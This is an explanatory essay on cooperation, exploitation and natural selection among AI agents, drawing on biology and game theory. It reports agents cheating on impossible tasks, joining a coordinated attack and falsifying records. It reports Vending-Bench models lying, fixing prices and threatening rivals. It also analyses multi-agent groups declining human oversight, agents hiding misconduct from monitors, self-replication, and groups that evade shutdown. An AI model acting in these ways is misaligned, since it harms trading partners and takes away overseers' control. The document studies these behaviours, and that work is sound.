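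With so many agents, even a rare tendency can be enough to start a group. If only one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, the chance that at least one of 20,000 does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{20{,}000} \approx 86\%.$$

The existence of the board therefore tells us little about what a typical agent would do.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results if researchers repeat the test in a closed environment with a way to attack a simulated outsider.

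| Change to the test | If agents join from trained obedience | If they join by contagion | If each makes the same choice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a model without subagent training | fewer attack | no change | no change |
| Hide the other agents' messages | fewer attack | fewer attack | no change |
| Show other agents declining, but giving no orders | no change | fewer attack | no change |

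Such a test would have to give every agent the same technical information. Otherwise, hiding the messages would also remove the methods that made the attack possible.

### Were the agents already cheating?

Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. The other agents' example may then have helped them justify what they were doing anyway, which could also explain why none of them reported the group. Wijk and colleagues later published findings that support him. The agents that found the board had usually received impossible tasks and were trying to get around them.

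The agents on the board also seem to have been a selected group. OpenAI has not published how many agents it launched, but "tens of thousands" implies at least 20,000. The 1,200 on the board were then at most 6 per cent, and the 700 attackers at most 3.5 per cent. If 30 per cent of the tasks were impossible, at least 6,000 agents received one, and no more than about a fifth of those joined the board. Some of the rest may have had too little time to find it. The rate of over 90 per cent for joining the attack therefore applies to agents already selected in this way, and we can't assume that others would have joined as readily.

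Selection doesn't explain everything the agents did. Cheating on a test is less serious than breaking into another company, and an agent that cheats to pass its own task has no obvious reason to sacrifice that task to help other agents. Contact also gave the agents abilities they lacked alone. The evidence lacks a comparison group of agents that had the same impossible tasks but couldn't communicate. If few of those agents attacked outsiders, contact would explain much of the behavior, even if every agent that made contact had already been cheating.

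### When a group stops accepting correction

Anderson cites the incident as a sign that a group can lack the safety properties of its members. His point about selection weakens that evidence, because agents that were already cheating were not safe individually. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) provides a mathematical argument that doesn't depend on the incident.

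Agrawal and colleagues study corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Each agent in their model can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had studied simpler cases, including two agents with identical beliefs. Agrawal and colleagues begin with an example where two countries' agents detect the same cyberthreat. The table gives A's payoff, then B's.

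| | B acts | B waits | B is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **A waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **A is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B is off, A gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so A accepts oversight when it is alone. The same is true of B. When both are running, it is stable for both to wait, since neither can gain by changing its choice. But it is also stable for both to act, because an agent that waits while the other acts gets 2 instead of 3.

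The outcome depends on what each agent expects the other to do. If A thinks B will act with probability $q$ and otherwise wait, A expects $4-q$ from acting and $6-4q$ from waiting, so acting is better when $q$ exceeds two thirds. Agrawal and colleagues call a group incorrigible if at least one such stable outcome contains an agent that would rather not wait. Their result means that the group can end up ignoring people, but not that it must.

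The two countries are rivals, but the problem can also arise when both agents and the people overseeing them share the same payoff. In the general model, an agent is unsure how valuable its action would be. Waiting lets a person block a harmful action, but the person may also block a good one by mistake. If the agent's estimate of the value follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it prefers to wait when

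$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means that the agent expects more human mistakes. Uncertainty makes an agent more willing to wait, and distrust of human judgment makes it less willing.

With $\sigma = \beta = 1$, the limit is 0.5, so an agent that values its action at 0.4 will wait for permission if it is alone. Now suppose there are two such agents, and their actions are worth an extra 0.15 when both act. If the first agent is going to act, the second agent's action adds 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, which is over the limit, so the second agent prefers to act without asking. The same is true in reverse, so the benefit of cooperation makes the group incorrigible by making it a stable outcome for both agents to act without permission.

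If the value of two actions taken together is exactly the sum of their separate values, agents that are corrigible alone remain corrigible in a group of any size. Agrawal and colleagues show that even small departures from this condition can break the guarantee.

Their analysis of those departures covers only two agents with fixed beliefs. It also leaves out communication, which could make a group more or less likely to wait for a person. Agents that can talk might agree to wait. On OpenAI's message board, one agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to data. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the plan, but the attack on Hugging Face went ahead.

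## What keeps cooperation from turning into exploitation?

Two agents will keep helping each other only while neither does better by taking the other's help and giving nothing back. Biologists have found several conditions that keep cheating from being the better strategy and tested them on birds, monkeys, plants and viruses. Each condition depends on properties of the partners that AI agents may not have.

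### Meeting again

Suppose that helping costs the helper $c$ and gives the partner $b$, and that after each meeting there is a probability $w$ that the same two will meet again. Two partners who help each other until one of them cheats can each expect a total of $(b-c)/(1-w)$. One who cheats from the start gets $b$ once and nothing afterwards. Helping is therefore the better choice when

$$w > \frac{c}{b}.$$

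Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton analysed reciprocity in 1981, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives its partner 4, reciprocity can resist exploitation only if the chance of meeting again exceeds one in four.

| Chance of meeting again | Average number of meetings | Total for a helper | Total for a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 3.3 | 4 |
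| 25% | 1.3 | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 30 | 4 |

David Stephens, Colleen McLinn and Jeffery Stevens (2002) tested reciprocity in captive blue jays that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma for food. The jays kept cooperating only if their partner reciprocated and the food built up over several rounds before they could eat it. When they could eat after every round, cooperation declined even with a reciprocating partner. Repetition sustains cooperation only if the players give future rounds enough weight. The language-model agents that drained a shared energy reserve did not seem to do this.

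The formula also assumes that a victim recognises the cheat next time. If recognition succeeds with probability $r$, and an unrecognised cheat gets the same help as a stranger, the condition becomes

$$wr > \frac{c}{b}.$$

Even when partners have a 90 per cent chance of meeting again, helping is worthwhile only if they recognise cheats more than 28 per cent of the time. An AI agent therefore needs a lasting identity, and its partners need a memory of past dealings. Many agents now have memory files, but their identities are much weaker. Anthropic points out that an operator can copy or repurpose an agent at will, and that agents enter a market with "no colleague who remembers them".

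### Choosing a partner

Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein developed the theory of biological markets in the 1990s. They argued that animals able to choose among partners get better terms when partners are plentiful, much as buyers do when there are many sellers.

Noë and colleagues tested this on wild vervet monkeys in South Africa in 2009. In each of two groups, they let one low-ranking female open a container of food for everyone. The others then groomed her more, relative to how much she groomed them. When a second female could open another container, the first lost part of that gain, although she still provided the same food.

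The option to leave also limits exploitation. If a partnership is worth 10 to an agent, its best alternative is worth 7 and switching loses 1 of that, the partner can worsen the terms by up to 4 before the agent would do better to leave. An agent that has no alternative, or cannot refuse, lacks this protection.

Agents can already turn down offers, as they did in Project Deal when trading employees' belongings. But an operator usually chooses which services an agent calls, and a subagent normally has to accept the work its coordinator sends. Even ten reviewing agents may offer little choice if they all run on one model, because an operator who replaces one for its mistakes may get the same mistakes from the next.

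### Withholding benefits

Bacteria called rhizobia live in small swellings, or nodules, on the roots of soybean plants. They turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. This work takes energy, so a strain that did less of it could put more into reproducing, and the plant could not move away from it.

Toby Kiers and colleagues (2003) forced rhizobia to stop supplying nitrogen by replacing the air around them with argon and oxygen. They did this to whole plants, to half of a root system and to single nodules. In each case, the rhizobia that supplied no nitrogen reproduced about half as much as those that did. The plant seemed to penalise the rhizobia that supplied none by reducing their oxygen.

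If every cheat loses half its offspring, cheating benefits the bacteria only if it would otherwise more than double their reproduction. If the plant penalized only half of the cheats, an increase of just over a third would be enough. The experiment used normally cooperative bacteria that could not do their job, so it shows that plants respond to poor service, but cheats might still evade detection.

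To sanction a partner that cheats, an AI agent needs evidence of the cheating and a benefit it can withhold. Logs provide plenty of evidence, although a model judging them may share the cheat's blind spots. Agents less often control the benefits. For example, a coding agent may detect that a reviewer is approving everything without reading it, but it can't withhold payment because the operator pays for both agents.

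### Sharing the same fate

Vertical transmission, from host to offspring, reduces how much a parasite benefits from harming its host. Suppose a host would have two offspring, and a parasite inside it could take resources that reduce this to an average of 1.6. The parasite would lose 0.4 inherited copies, so taking them benefits the parasite only if it gains more than 0.4 new infections elsewhere, and never if it can't spread elsewhere.

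James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice (1991) tested this with viruses that infect bacteria without killing them. When the viruses could pass only from a bacterium to its descendants, those that harmed their hosts least took over. When they could also infect other bacteria, more harmful ones did better.

Anya Vostinar and Charles Ofria studied this question in Symbulation, a simulation in which hosts and symbionts evolve to help or exploit each other. Researchers can set the rate of vertical transmission, which is how often a symbiont passes to its host's offspring. Higher rates favoured mutualism. At intermediate rates, however, less mutualism evolved when organisms interacted only with their neighbours than when the population was well mixed. Keeping partners close together therefore doesn't always favour mutualism, even though it makes repeated meetings more likely.

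For AI agents, the equivalent is that one agent must lose when its partner does badly. Engineers can arrange this in training by giving both agents the same reward, as in cooperative co-evolution. It is uncommon after deployment, because a failure usually harms the operators and leaves the agents unaffected. Passing memory from an agent to its successors is not enough by itself. Misaligned goals have been able to persist that way because nothing removed the agents that carried them.

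| Mechanism | What AI agents need | What they have in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated meetings | lasting identity, memory of past dealings | memory files, but identities that are easy to copy or abandon |
| Partner choice | ability to refuse, good alternatives | they can refuse offers, but operators choose most partners |
| Sanctions | evidence of cheating, something to withhold | detailed logs, but little control over payment |
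| Vertical transmission | shared fortunes | shared rewards in some training, but rarely in deployment |

These mechanisms protect the members of a cartel as readily as those of an honest partnership. For example, two sellers that meet every day, remember past dealings and can punish each other for cutting prices are well placed to keep prices high.

### Punishment and reputation among language models

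Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tried to evolve cooperation among language-model agents in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). In each round, one agent could give some of its resources to another, which received twice the amount given. The pairs kept changing, so a generous agent could gain only if others heard about its behaviour and rewarded it.

Each agent wrote a strategy before playing. The half with the most resources at the end survived to the next generation, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over the generations, cooperation grew reliably among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not among those using Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o.

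Vallinder and Hughes then let agents punish a recipient by spending some of their own resources to remove twice as much from it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did even better with this option, while the other two models did not benefit. Punishment is hard to sustain because the punisher gives up resources while everyone gains from the better behaviour that follows, so each agent does better by leaving the punishing to others.

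Agents also need enough information to punish the right targets, because an agent that refuses to give may be greedy or may be punishing a greedy recipient. The agents therefore saw a short record of earlier moves, meant to be just enough for them to judge whether a refusal was justified. In informal trials, models without instruction training could not make use of a fuller history.

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) combined reputation with partner choice in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. Agents formed opinions of one another from direct dealings and gossip, and could cut ties with those they distrusted. Cooperation survived in all three scenarios tested, and exploitative agents became isolated. But the agents preferred to share good news about others, which is a weakness in a system that relies on gossip to expose cheats.

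More capable models aren't necessarily better at using rewards and punishments to sustain cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues let agents choose whether to join an institution whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. Some ordinary models kept cooperation high, but OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, did much worse. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, so the ranking is out of date, but the study still shows that being able to punish free-riders doesn't guarantee that agents will cooperate.

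Anthropic's August 2026 experiments used much newer models and still ended in sabotage, collusion or joint defection in several settings. Anthropic concludes that good behaviour by individual agents does not reliably produce coordination.

### The cost of resisting exploitation

Developers could instead train each agent to protect itself. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents. The *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, says this training inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, so Anthropic removed it.

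According to Anderson, Claude models trained to resist adversarial agents lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation made by the testing company Andon Labs. In the Arena, several agents run competing vending machine businesses and can email one another. In the single-player version, Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with \$500 and runs a business for a simulated year, negotiating by email with suppliers, some of whom are frauds.

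Anderson's further claim that these behaviours disappeared when Anthropic removed the training is only partly right. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model showed none of the earlier deception or attempts to gain power over rivals, but still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models. In one run it agreed to a price deal, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent, and later noted that the collusion had "held perfectly". It also often threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price, a sanction used to protect a cartel.

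Opus 4.8 was much easier to exploit than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than \$9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also agreed to pay suppliers about twice as much as Opus 4.7 had negotiated. The table shows the final balances in Vending-Bench 2 at two effort settings, which affect how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
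|---|---|---|---|
| High | \$7,971 | \$5,787 | −27% |
| Max | \$10,937 | \$2,992 | −73% |

The larger loss probably also has another cause. At Max, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as it did at High or as Opus 4.7 did at Max. Andon Labs suspects that the model therefore filled its working memory more often and had to replace more of its record with summaries. At High, where this happened less, Opus 4.8 still did worse than Opus 4.7.

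Even the 27 per cent can't all be due to lower resistance to exploitation. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty and overpriced its drinks. Those are failures of business sense, and Anthropic had removed the business training too. The two models may also differ in other ways. A proper removal test would train one model twice, once with the adversarial exercises and once without, and keep everything else the same.

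Opus 4.8 was also somewhat more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly obeys instructions contained in outside text. The LessWrong commentary *Claude Opus 4.8* speculates that removing the training caused this too. Anthropic says its external safeguards closed the gap in practice.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 went back to deceptive negotiation after the earlier improvement in honesty. For example, it told a supplier about a competing offer that did not exist. It also planned to turn a rival into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". If the plan had worked, the rival would have lost the ability to leave, which partner choice relies on.

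Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in five runs of Arena, an Andon Labs business simulation, and was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted some of these proposals and GPT-5.5 accepted none. In Andon Labs' other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collusion.

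Fable 5 finished behind both rivals in the Arena despite its tactics. GPT-5.5's results suggest that an agent can compete successfully without this kind of deception, although GPT-5.5 has joined price cartels in other runs. The trade-off between honesty and resistance to exploitation may therefore come from how Anthropic trained its models. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business skills without the misconduct.

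Anderson expects similar problems from other kinds of training. If developers reward each agent for its apparent share of a group's success, agents may learn to take credit for others' work or hide their own so that others can't copy it. Adding a model to monitor for misconduct may not solve this, because training also favours agents that hide misconduct from the monitor as long as misconduct raises their reward.

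### Changing the agents or their surroundings

Training changes what an agent tends to do in every setting, and its effects can be hard to confine, as the Vending-Bench results show. Changing an agent's environment can make exploitation unprofitable without changing any weights. The simulation gave agents a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, and Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down collusion because it thought colluding might break the rules or bring a penalty. Andon Labs contrasts this reasoning with that of earlier Claude models, which often gave ethical reasons for behaving well. The refusals suggest that a credible chance of punishment can influence even an agent that has no objection to cheating.

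*Institutional AI* (2026), by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, compared the two approaches. Agents sold goods in a simulated market under one of three conditions: no rules, a prompt that prohibited collusion, or a published set of rules that a separate program enforced with penalties. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without rules and in 5.6 per cent with enforcement. The prompt alone did not reliably reduce collusion. However, prompting is a weak way to change an agent, so the experiment does not show how enforcement compares with better training. The simulation also let a program observe the sellers' decisions, while real regulators see much less.

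Penalties work only if cheats can be identified. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving running copies of AI systems identifiers that could carry information such as safety certificates and past incidents. Such identifiers would raise $r$, the chance of recognising a cheat in the reciprocity formula.

An identifier is of little use if a cheat can get a new one for free. Suppose an agent cheats at every meeting and takes a new identity each time at a price of $k$. It earns $b-k$ per meeting and an honest agent earns $b-c$, so honesty pays only if

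$$k > c.$$

An agent can escape a reputation for cheating by taking a new identity, so a new identity must cost more than the agent saves by cheating. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that when new names are free, communities have to distrust newcomers somewhat, which burdens honest newcomers too. If operators had to put down a deposit for each new identity and lost it when the agent cheated, new identities would be expensive only for cheats.

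Tying identifiers to operators would also deal with copying, because a hundred copies of an agent could each have a clean record but would all share one operator's deposit. The operator would then have a reason to monitor its agents and a stake in how the agents' partners fare.

Identifiers cannot prevent harms that come from many agents together. When agents flood a shared job queue, as Anthropic's did, a limit on total requests or a fairer queue might be the remedy. A legal article, *Agents in a Tangled Bank*, draws on environmental law and research on multi-agent systems to argue for adding system-level rules of this kind to the rules for individual agents, because agents operate among other agents, people, institutions and living ecosystems. Fisheries law can similarly limit the total catch as well as the equipment each boat may use.

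Governments have also begun to look beyond single agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for the Australian government that covers agents deployed across organisational boundaries. Those boundaries matter because when two companies' agents deal with each other, no single operator can see both sides or penalise both.

System-level rules also have to specify who can see the records. In a recent Vending-Bench test, agents competed under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Buyers benefit when a cartel breaks down like this. A public register of every agent's identity and prices would help buyers avoid cheats, but it would also help colluding sellers catch any member that cut its price.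 Anthropic's pricing agents needed only a public list to match prices. Where collusion is a danger, it would be safer to give the full records to a regulator and show other agents only a partner's history of fraud or broken contracts.

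## Are AI systems subject to natural selection?

When biologists predict that a parasite will become milder if it passes only from parent to offspring, they assume natural selection acts on the parasite. In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must vary, offspring must inherit some of that variation, and the inherited differences must affect how well members survive or reproduce.

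The conditions for natural selection don't include genes, so they can apply to AI systems. Whether AI systems meet them depends on whether "AI system" means a model's weights, the instructions an agent stores, or a whole product.

| | Variation | Inheritance | Differences in reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | developers fine-tune and merge models | strong in copies and fine-tuned models, weak in models trained from scratch | developers build on some models far more than others |
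| Stored instructions | agents and operators edit them | strong if agents copy the text, weak if they retell it | agents pass some texts on more often |
| Products | companies offer different features | new versions keep many features, but rivals copy them too | customers buy some products more than others |

Weights easily meet the first two conditions. The third is harder to establish, because a model can have many descendants for reasons unrelated to its weights, such as its developer's fame.

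Stored instructions are the best candidates for natural selection, because agents can edit and copy them within minutes. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes checking whether a system of agents contains a working evolutionary loop. The check would look for new copies, persistent prompts or memories, ways for these to change, pressures that favour some variants over others, and access to outside systems. The paper would also require developers to keep lineage records of prompts and memories, which would let researchers see which texts left descendants.

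Products can inherit features from rivals as well as from their own earlier versions. If ten companies copy a rival's feature within a month, the feature has spread, but the rival's product has no more descendants than before.

Lewontin's conditions can also be met with or without someone choosing what survives. They hold when a breeder lets only gentle dogs have puppies, and when a cold winter kills the dogs with thin coats. Developers who test several versions of a model and release one act like the breeder. A text that spreads because agents happen to copy it often is more like the dogs that survive the winter, since nobody chose it. Darwin described a middle case, unconscious selection, in which people change a breed without meaning to by keeping the animals they like best. Customers who always choose the fastest coding agent may be changing coding agents in the same way.

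### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems. A system is selfish in his sense if its behaviour spreads its own information at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. His argument has four premises:

1. There will be many different AI agents. Later ones will resemble earlier ones, and some will spread more than others.
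2. Companies and governments that hand decisions to AI will outcompete those that don't, so human oversight will weaken.
3. Agents with weaker constraints will usually do better because they have more options. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and more.
4. Kinship and reciprocity, which can make altruism pay among animals, won't make it pay for advanced AI systems to be altruistic towards people.

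He concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build unselfish ones.

The premise about variation and inheritance is sound. Hendrycks points out that even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse successful designs and data. The premise about reciprocity also fits the formula for repeated meetings, in which helping is worthwhile only if $w > c/b$. If people could offer an advanced system almost nothing, $b$ would be close to zero, and no chance $w$ of meeting again would be high enough.

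The premise that fewer constraints give an agent an advantage is weaker, because customers may leave, rivals may retaliate, and developers may retrain the agent in response to what it does with its extra options. Claude Fable 5 used deception and proposed price cartels in Vending-Bench Arena but finished behind both rivals. Five runs of a simulation can't refute a general tendency, but they show that agents with fewer constraints don't always do better.

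### The comparison with domestic animals

Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks starts from this broad definition of natural selection but draws a conclusion that follows only if the selection is blind. Many dog breeds descend from animals that people chose for obedience and low aggression, and dogs that attacked people often left no offspring. This selection meets Lewontin's conditions but produces the opposite of selfishness.

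In one sense, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems are still domesticated in this sense because people decide which models to develop and release. Domesticated systems are not necessarily safe, since an army could breed them for lethality just as some breeders have selected dogs for aggression.

Hendrycks might reply that competition forces developers to choose dangerous traits. Boudry and Friederich answer with the history of aviation. Airlines competed for passengers who cared about safety, regulators set standards, and flying became much safer as a result. They admit that AI has a wider range of uses than aircraft and that engineers understand it less well, but they see no reason why either difference would favour selfishness in particular.

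Their reply shows that selfishness does not follow from competition alone. It is less reassuring about other faults, because breeders can select only on what they observe. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that developers will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, which can leave rare catastrophic failures undetected. Suppose a fault appears in one task out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 tasks misses it with probability

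$$(1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 90\%.$$

If the developer then releases the model and customers give it a million tasks, it will fail about 100 times. Nobody selected for the fault or could effectively select against it.

### Evolvable AI

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels use the term evolvable AI for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. In their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

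They think that current methods are moving towards the ecosystem scenario. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model write modified versions, and tests them. Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce, so this is still breeding. Tierra fits the ecosystem scenario much better, because its programs competed for memory and processor time without anyone scoring them.

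Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also disagree with Boudry about what happens when many people modify and share models. They say this looks more like ecology than husbandry, because users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which systems spread. Boudry compares it to the history of dogs and crops, which thousands of breeders shaped without a central plan. He thinks this variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. That may be true of the average system, but the good behaviour of other systems doesn't help someone attacked by one that a criminal selected.

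The trio also worry that developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could make them harder to control, whereas farmers select mostly for traits such as milk or fur. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any person without becoming harder to control. The comparison is limited, because a chess program only chooses moves, while an agent may have login details and internet access.

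Boudry also attributes much of the apparent deception by language models to their tendency to continue any story they are given. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) is a version of his essay from May, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Some of those agents falsified parts of their records during a cybersecurity test, which is hard to explain as acting out a story about a rogue AI. His narrower point still holds, because there is no evidence that deceptive agents had outcompeted honest ones over many generations.

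The two sides draw different conclusions from the prospect of AI improving by design. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warned in a statement that evolvable AI could improve this way instead of waiting for useful mutations, which would make its evolution alarmingly fast. Boudry and Friederich argue that improvement by design makes evolution less blind and so less likely to produce selfishness. Both can be right, since evolution could be faster and still be less likely to produce selfishness.

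### Change without selection

A trait can become more or less common in a population without any selection. The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to extend Darwin's theory beyond biology, separates two causes of change:

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

Here $z$ is a trait, $w$ is the number of copies a member leaves, and bars indicate averages. The first term is positive if members with more of the trait leave more copies. The second measures how much the copies differ from their originals.

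Suppose 20 of 100 agents cheat. Operators replace each cheat with 1.5 copies on average and each honest agent with one, so there are now 30 cheats among 110 agents. If the developer then retrains the copies and a third of the cheats become honest, 20 cheats remain.

| Cause | Change in the share of cheats |
|---|---|
| cheats leave more copies | +7.3 points |
| retraining makes some copies honest | −9.1 points |
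| total | −1.8 points |

Cheating became rarer even though selection favoured it, so someone who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that honest agents had outcompeted the cheats. A population can also change without selection, as when a developer updates its model and every agent starts writing shorter messages, although no agent left more copies than another.

### When luck decides

Random drift is change that comes from chance differences in which members leave copies. In a standard model of population genetics, suppose that two variants each make up half of a population of size $N$, and one leaves a fraction $s$ more copies than the other. The better variant eventually takes over with probability of about

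$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-Ns}}.$$

The winner is almost random if the product $Ns$ is far below 1, and selection prevails if it is well above 1. The table assumes a 1 per cent advantage.

| Population | $Ns$ | Chance that the better variant wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 73% |
| 500 | 5 | 99.3% |

A new variant that has a small advantage will still usually disappear by chance, because it starts as a single copy. Even in a very large population, a variant with a 1 per cent advantage is lost about 98 per cent of the time.

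Drift could matter for AI products because there are few of them. If ten companies sell reviewing agents and five use each of two designs, a 5 per cent advantage gives the better design only a 62 per cent chance of replacing the other. But when customers test both designs and switch to the better one, its advantage is much larger than 5 per cent and luck matters less.

### Drift in groups of language models

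*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) studied drift in what agents say. In the experiments, agents had to name an object that had no correct name. In each exchange, one agent said a name and another added it to its memory. The groups tended to settle on a single name, even when no agent had preferred it at the start.

His model explains why. Each agent has a probability of using each name, but it can say only one at a time. When a listener hears a name, it moves its own probabilities a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards always using that name. If all agents are evenly split between two names and $\alpha = 0.2$, the first listener's probability of using whichever name it hears rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The listener is then more likely to repeat that name, so a preference that arose by chance can spread. If agents could send their exact probabilities instead, an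 evenly split group would stay evenly split.

Tanaka then added a small bias $h$ towards one of two names. The favoured name wins with probability of about

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-mNh/\alpha}},$$

where $m$ is the number of names in each message. This is the formula for two competing variants, with $mh/\alpha$ in place of $s$. With an invented bias of 0.01, $\alpha = 0.2$ and one name per message, the favoured name wins about 60 per cent of the time in a group of 8 and practically always in a group of 800.

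Experiments with GPT-4o showed the same pattern. With the names "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied from run to run in groups of 8, but "Cat" won consistently in groups of 800. In Tanaka's tests with both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of exchanges a group needed to reach agreement grew roughly with the square of its size, as his model predicts.

The number of agents never changed in these experiments, so drift and selection acted on the names, not the agents. Tanaka also paired agents at random and gave them no task with a right answer, whereas real agents often talk to a few regular partners and can check some claims.

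*Cognitive Cells* (2026) applies the result to groups that have to answer questions. It says that agreement produced by drift is noise, and predicts that the correct option will win reliably when biases or evidence are strong enough, which holds only if they favour that option. When Anthropic gave groups of agents shared facts that favoured the wrong choice, the groups chose wrongly more than half the time with most models. Researchers can detect drift by repeating a run to see whether the winner changes, but they need an independent source for the correct answer to tell whether a consistent winner is right.

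### Does shutting groups down select for persistence?

If operators shut down groups of agents that misbehave, the remaining groups may be those that are hardest to detect or stop. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar argument about evolvable AI, comparing imperfect control to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria but leave the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry quotes this argument and largely accepts it.

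The comparison depends on what replaces the groups that are shut down. Suppose there are 100 misbehaving groups, 10 of which are hard to detect. In each search, operators shut down 90 per cent of the easily detected groups and half of the hard-to-detect ones. The table shows the average result after three searches.

| Replacements | Groups | Share that is hard to detect |
|---|---|---|
| none | about 1 | 93% |
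| copies of surviving groups | 100 | 93% |
| new groups like the original 100 | 100 | 16% |

If no new groups replace those removed, the survivors are unusually hard to detect, but the problem has nearly disappeared. If new groups copy the survivors' files, the comparison with antibiotics fits. If new groups instead come from the operator's original setup, the share that is hard to detect never rises above about 17 per cent, however often operators search.

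To support the claim, researchers would need to show that groups already differed in how easy they were to stop, that these differences predicted which groups survived, and that later groups inherited them. They would also need to compare the survivors with the groups that random shutdowns would have left. No published study of the 2026 incidents has done this. Inheritance seems possible, because agents can copy memory files and developers may train new models on records of runs that monitors failed to flag.

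Selection may not require reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* describes a simulation in which units can evolve without leaving offspring, because they change their surroundings. A group of agents might similarly change its surroundings by leaving accounts or message boards that help the group continue. One agent in AISI's tests left accounts that later agents used, but there is no evidence that this made any group last longer.

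### Copying without people

People would lose more control over selection if AI systems could copy themselves and obtain their own computing power. Boudry and Friederich call this going feral and agree with Hendrycks that it would be dangerous. They add that even then selection might not be blind, because intelligent systems could plan their own development.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that success rates in AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the abilities it tracks have improved only in controlled, simplified environments. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to obtain computing power and keep access to it. Completing a series of tasks is also harder than completing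 any one of them. If copying required five independent steps, each with a 60 per cent chance of success, the whole attempt would have only about an 8 per cent chance.

AISI's benchmark results are from 2025, and newer models may do better. AISI found no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. Müller and colleagues cite both earlier and later experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases without an explicit instruction to do so. For evolution to occur, copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and continue for many generations. An exact copy of a model's weights adds no variation.

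### Mutualism and parasitism without selection

Many conclusions about mutualism and parasitism hold even if selection on AI systems turns out to be weak. Codex solves more tasks with Claude as its reviewer whether or not anyone makes more copies of either. A buyer who pays a cartel's price loses money even if the cartel's methods never spread. A system can also come to depend on a partner without selection, because an operator who compares costs can decide to drop an ability from the system and rely on the partner for it.

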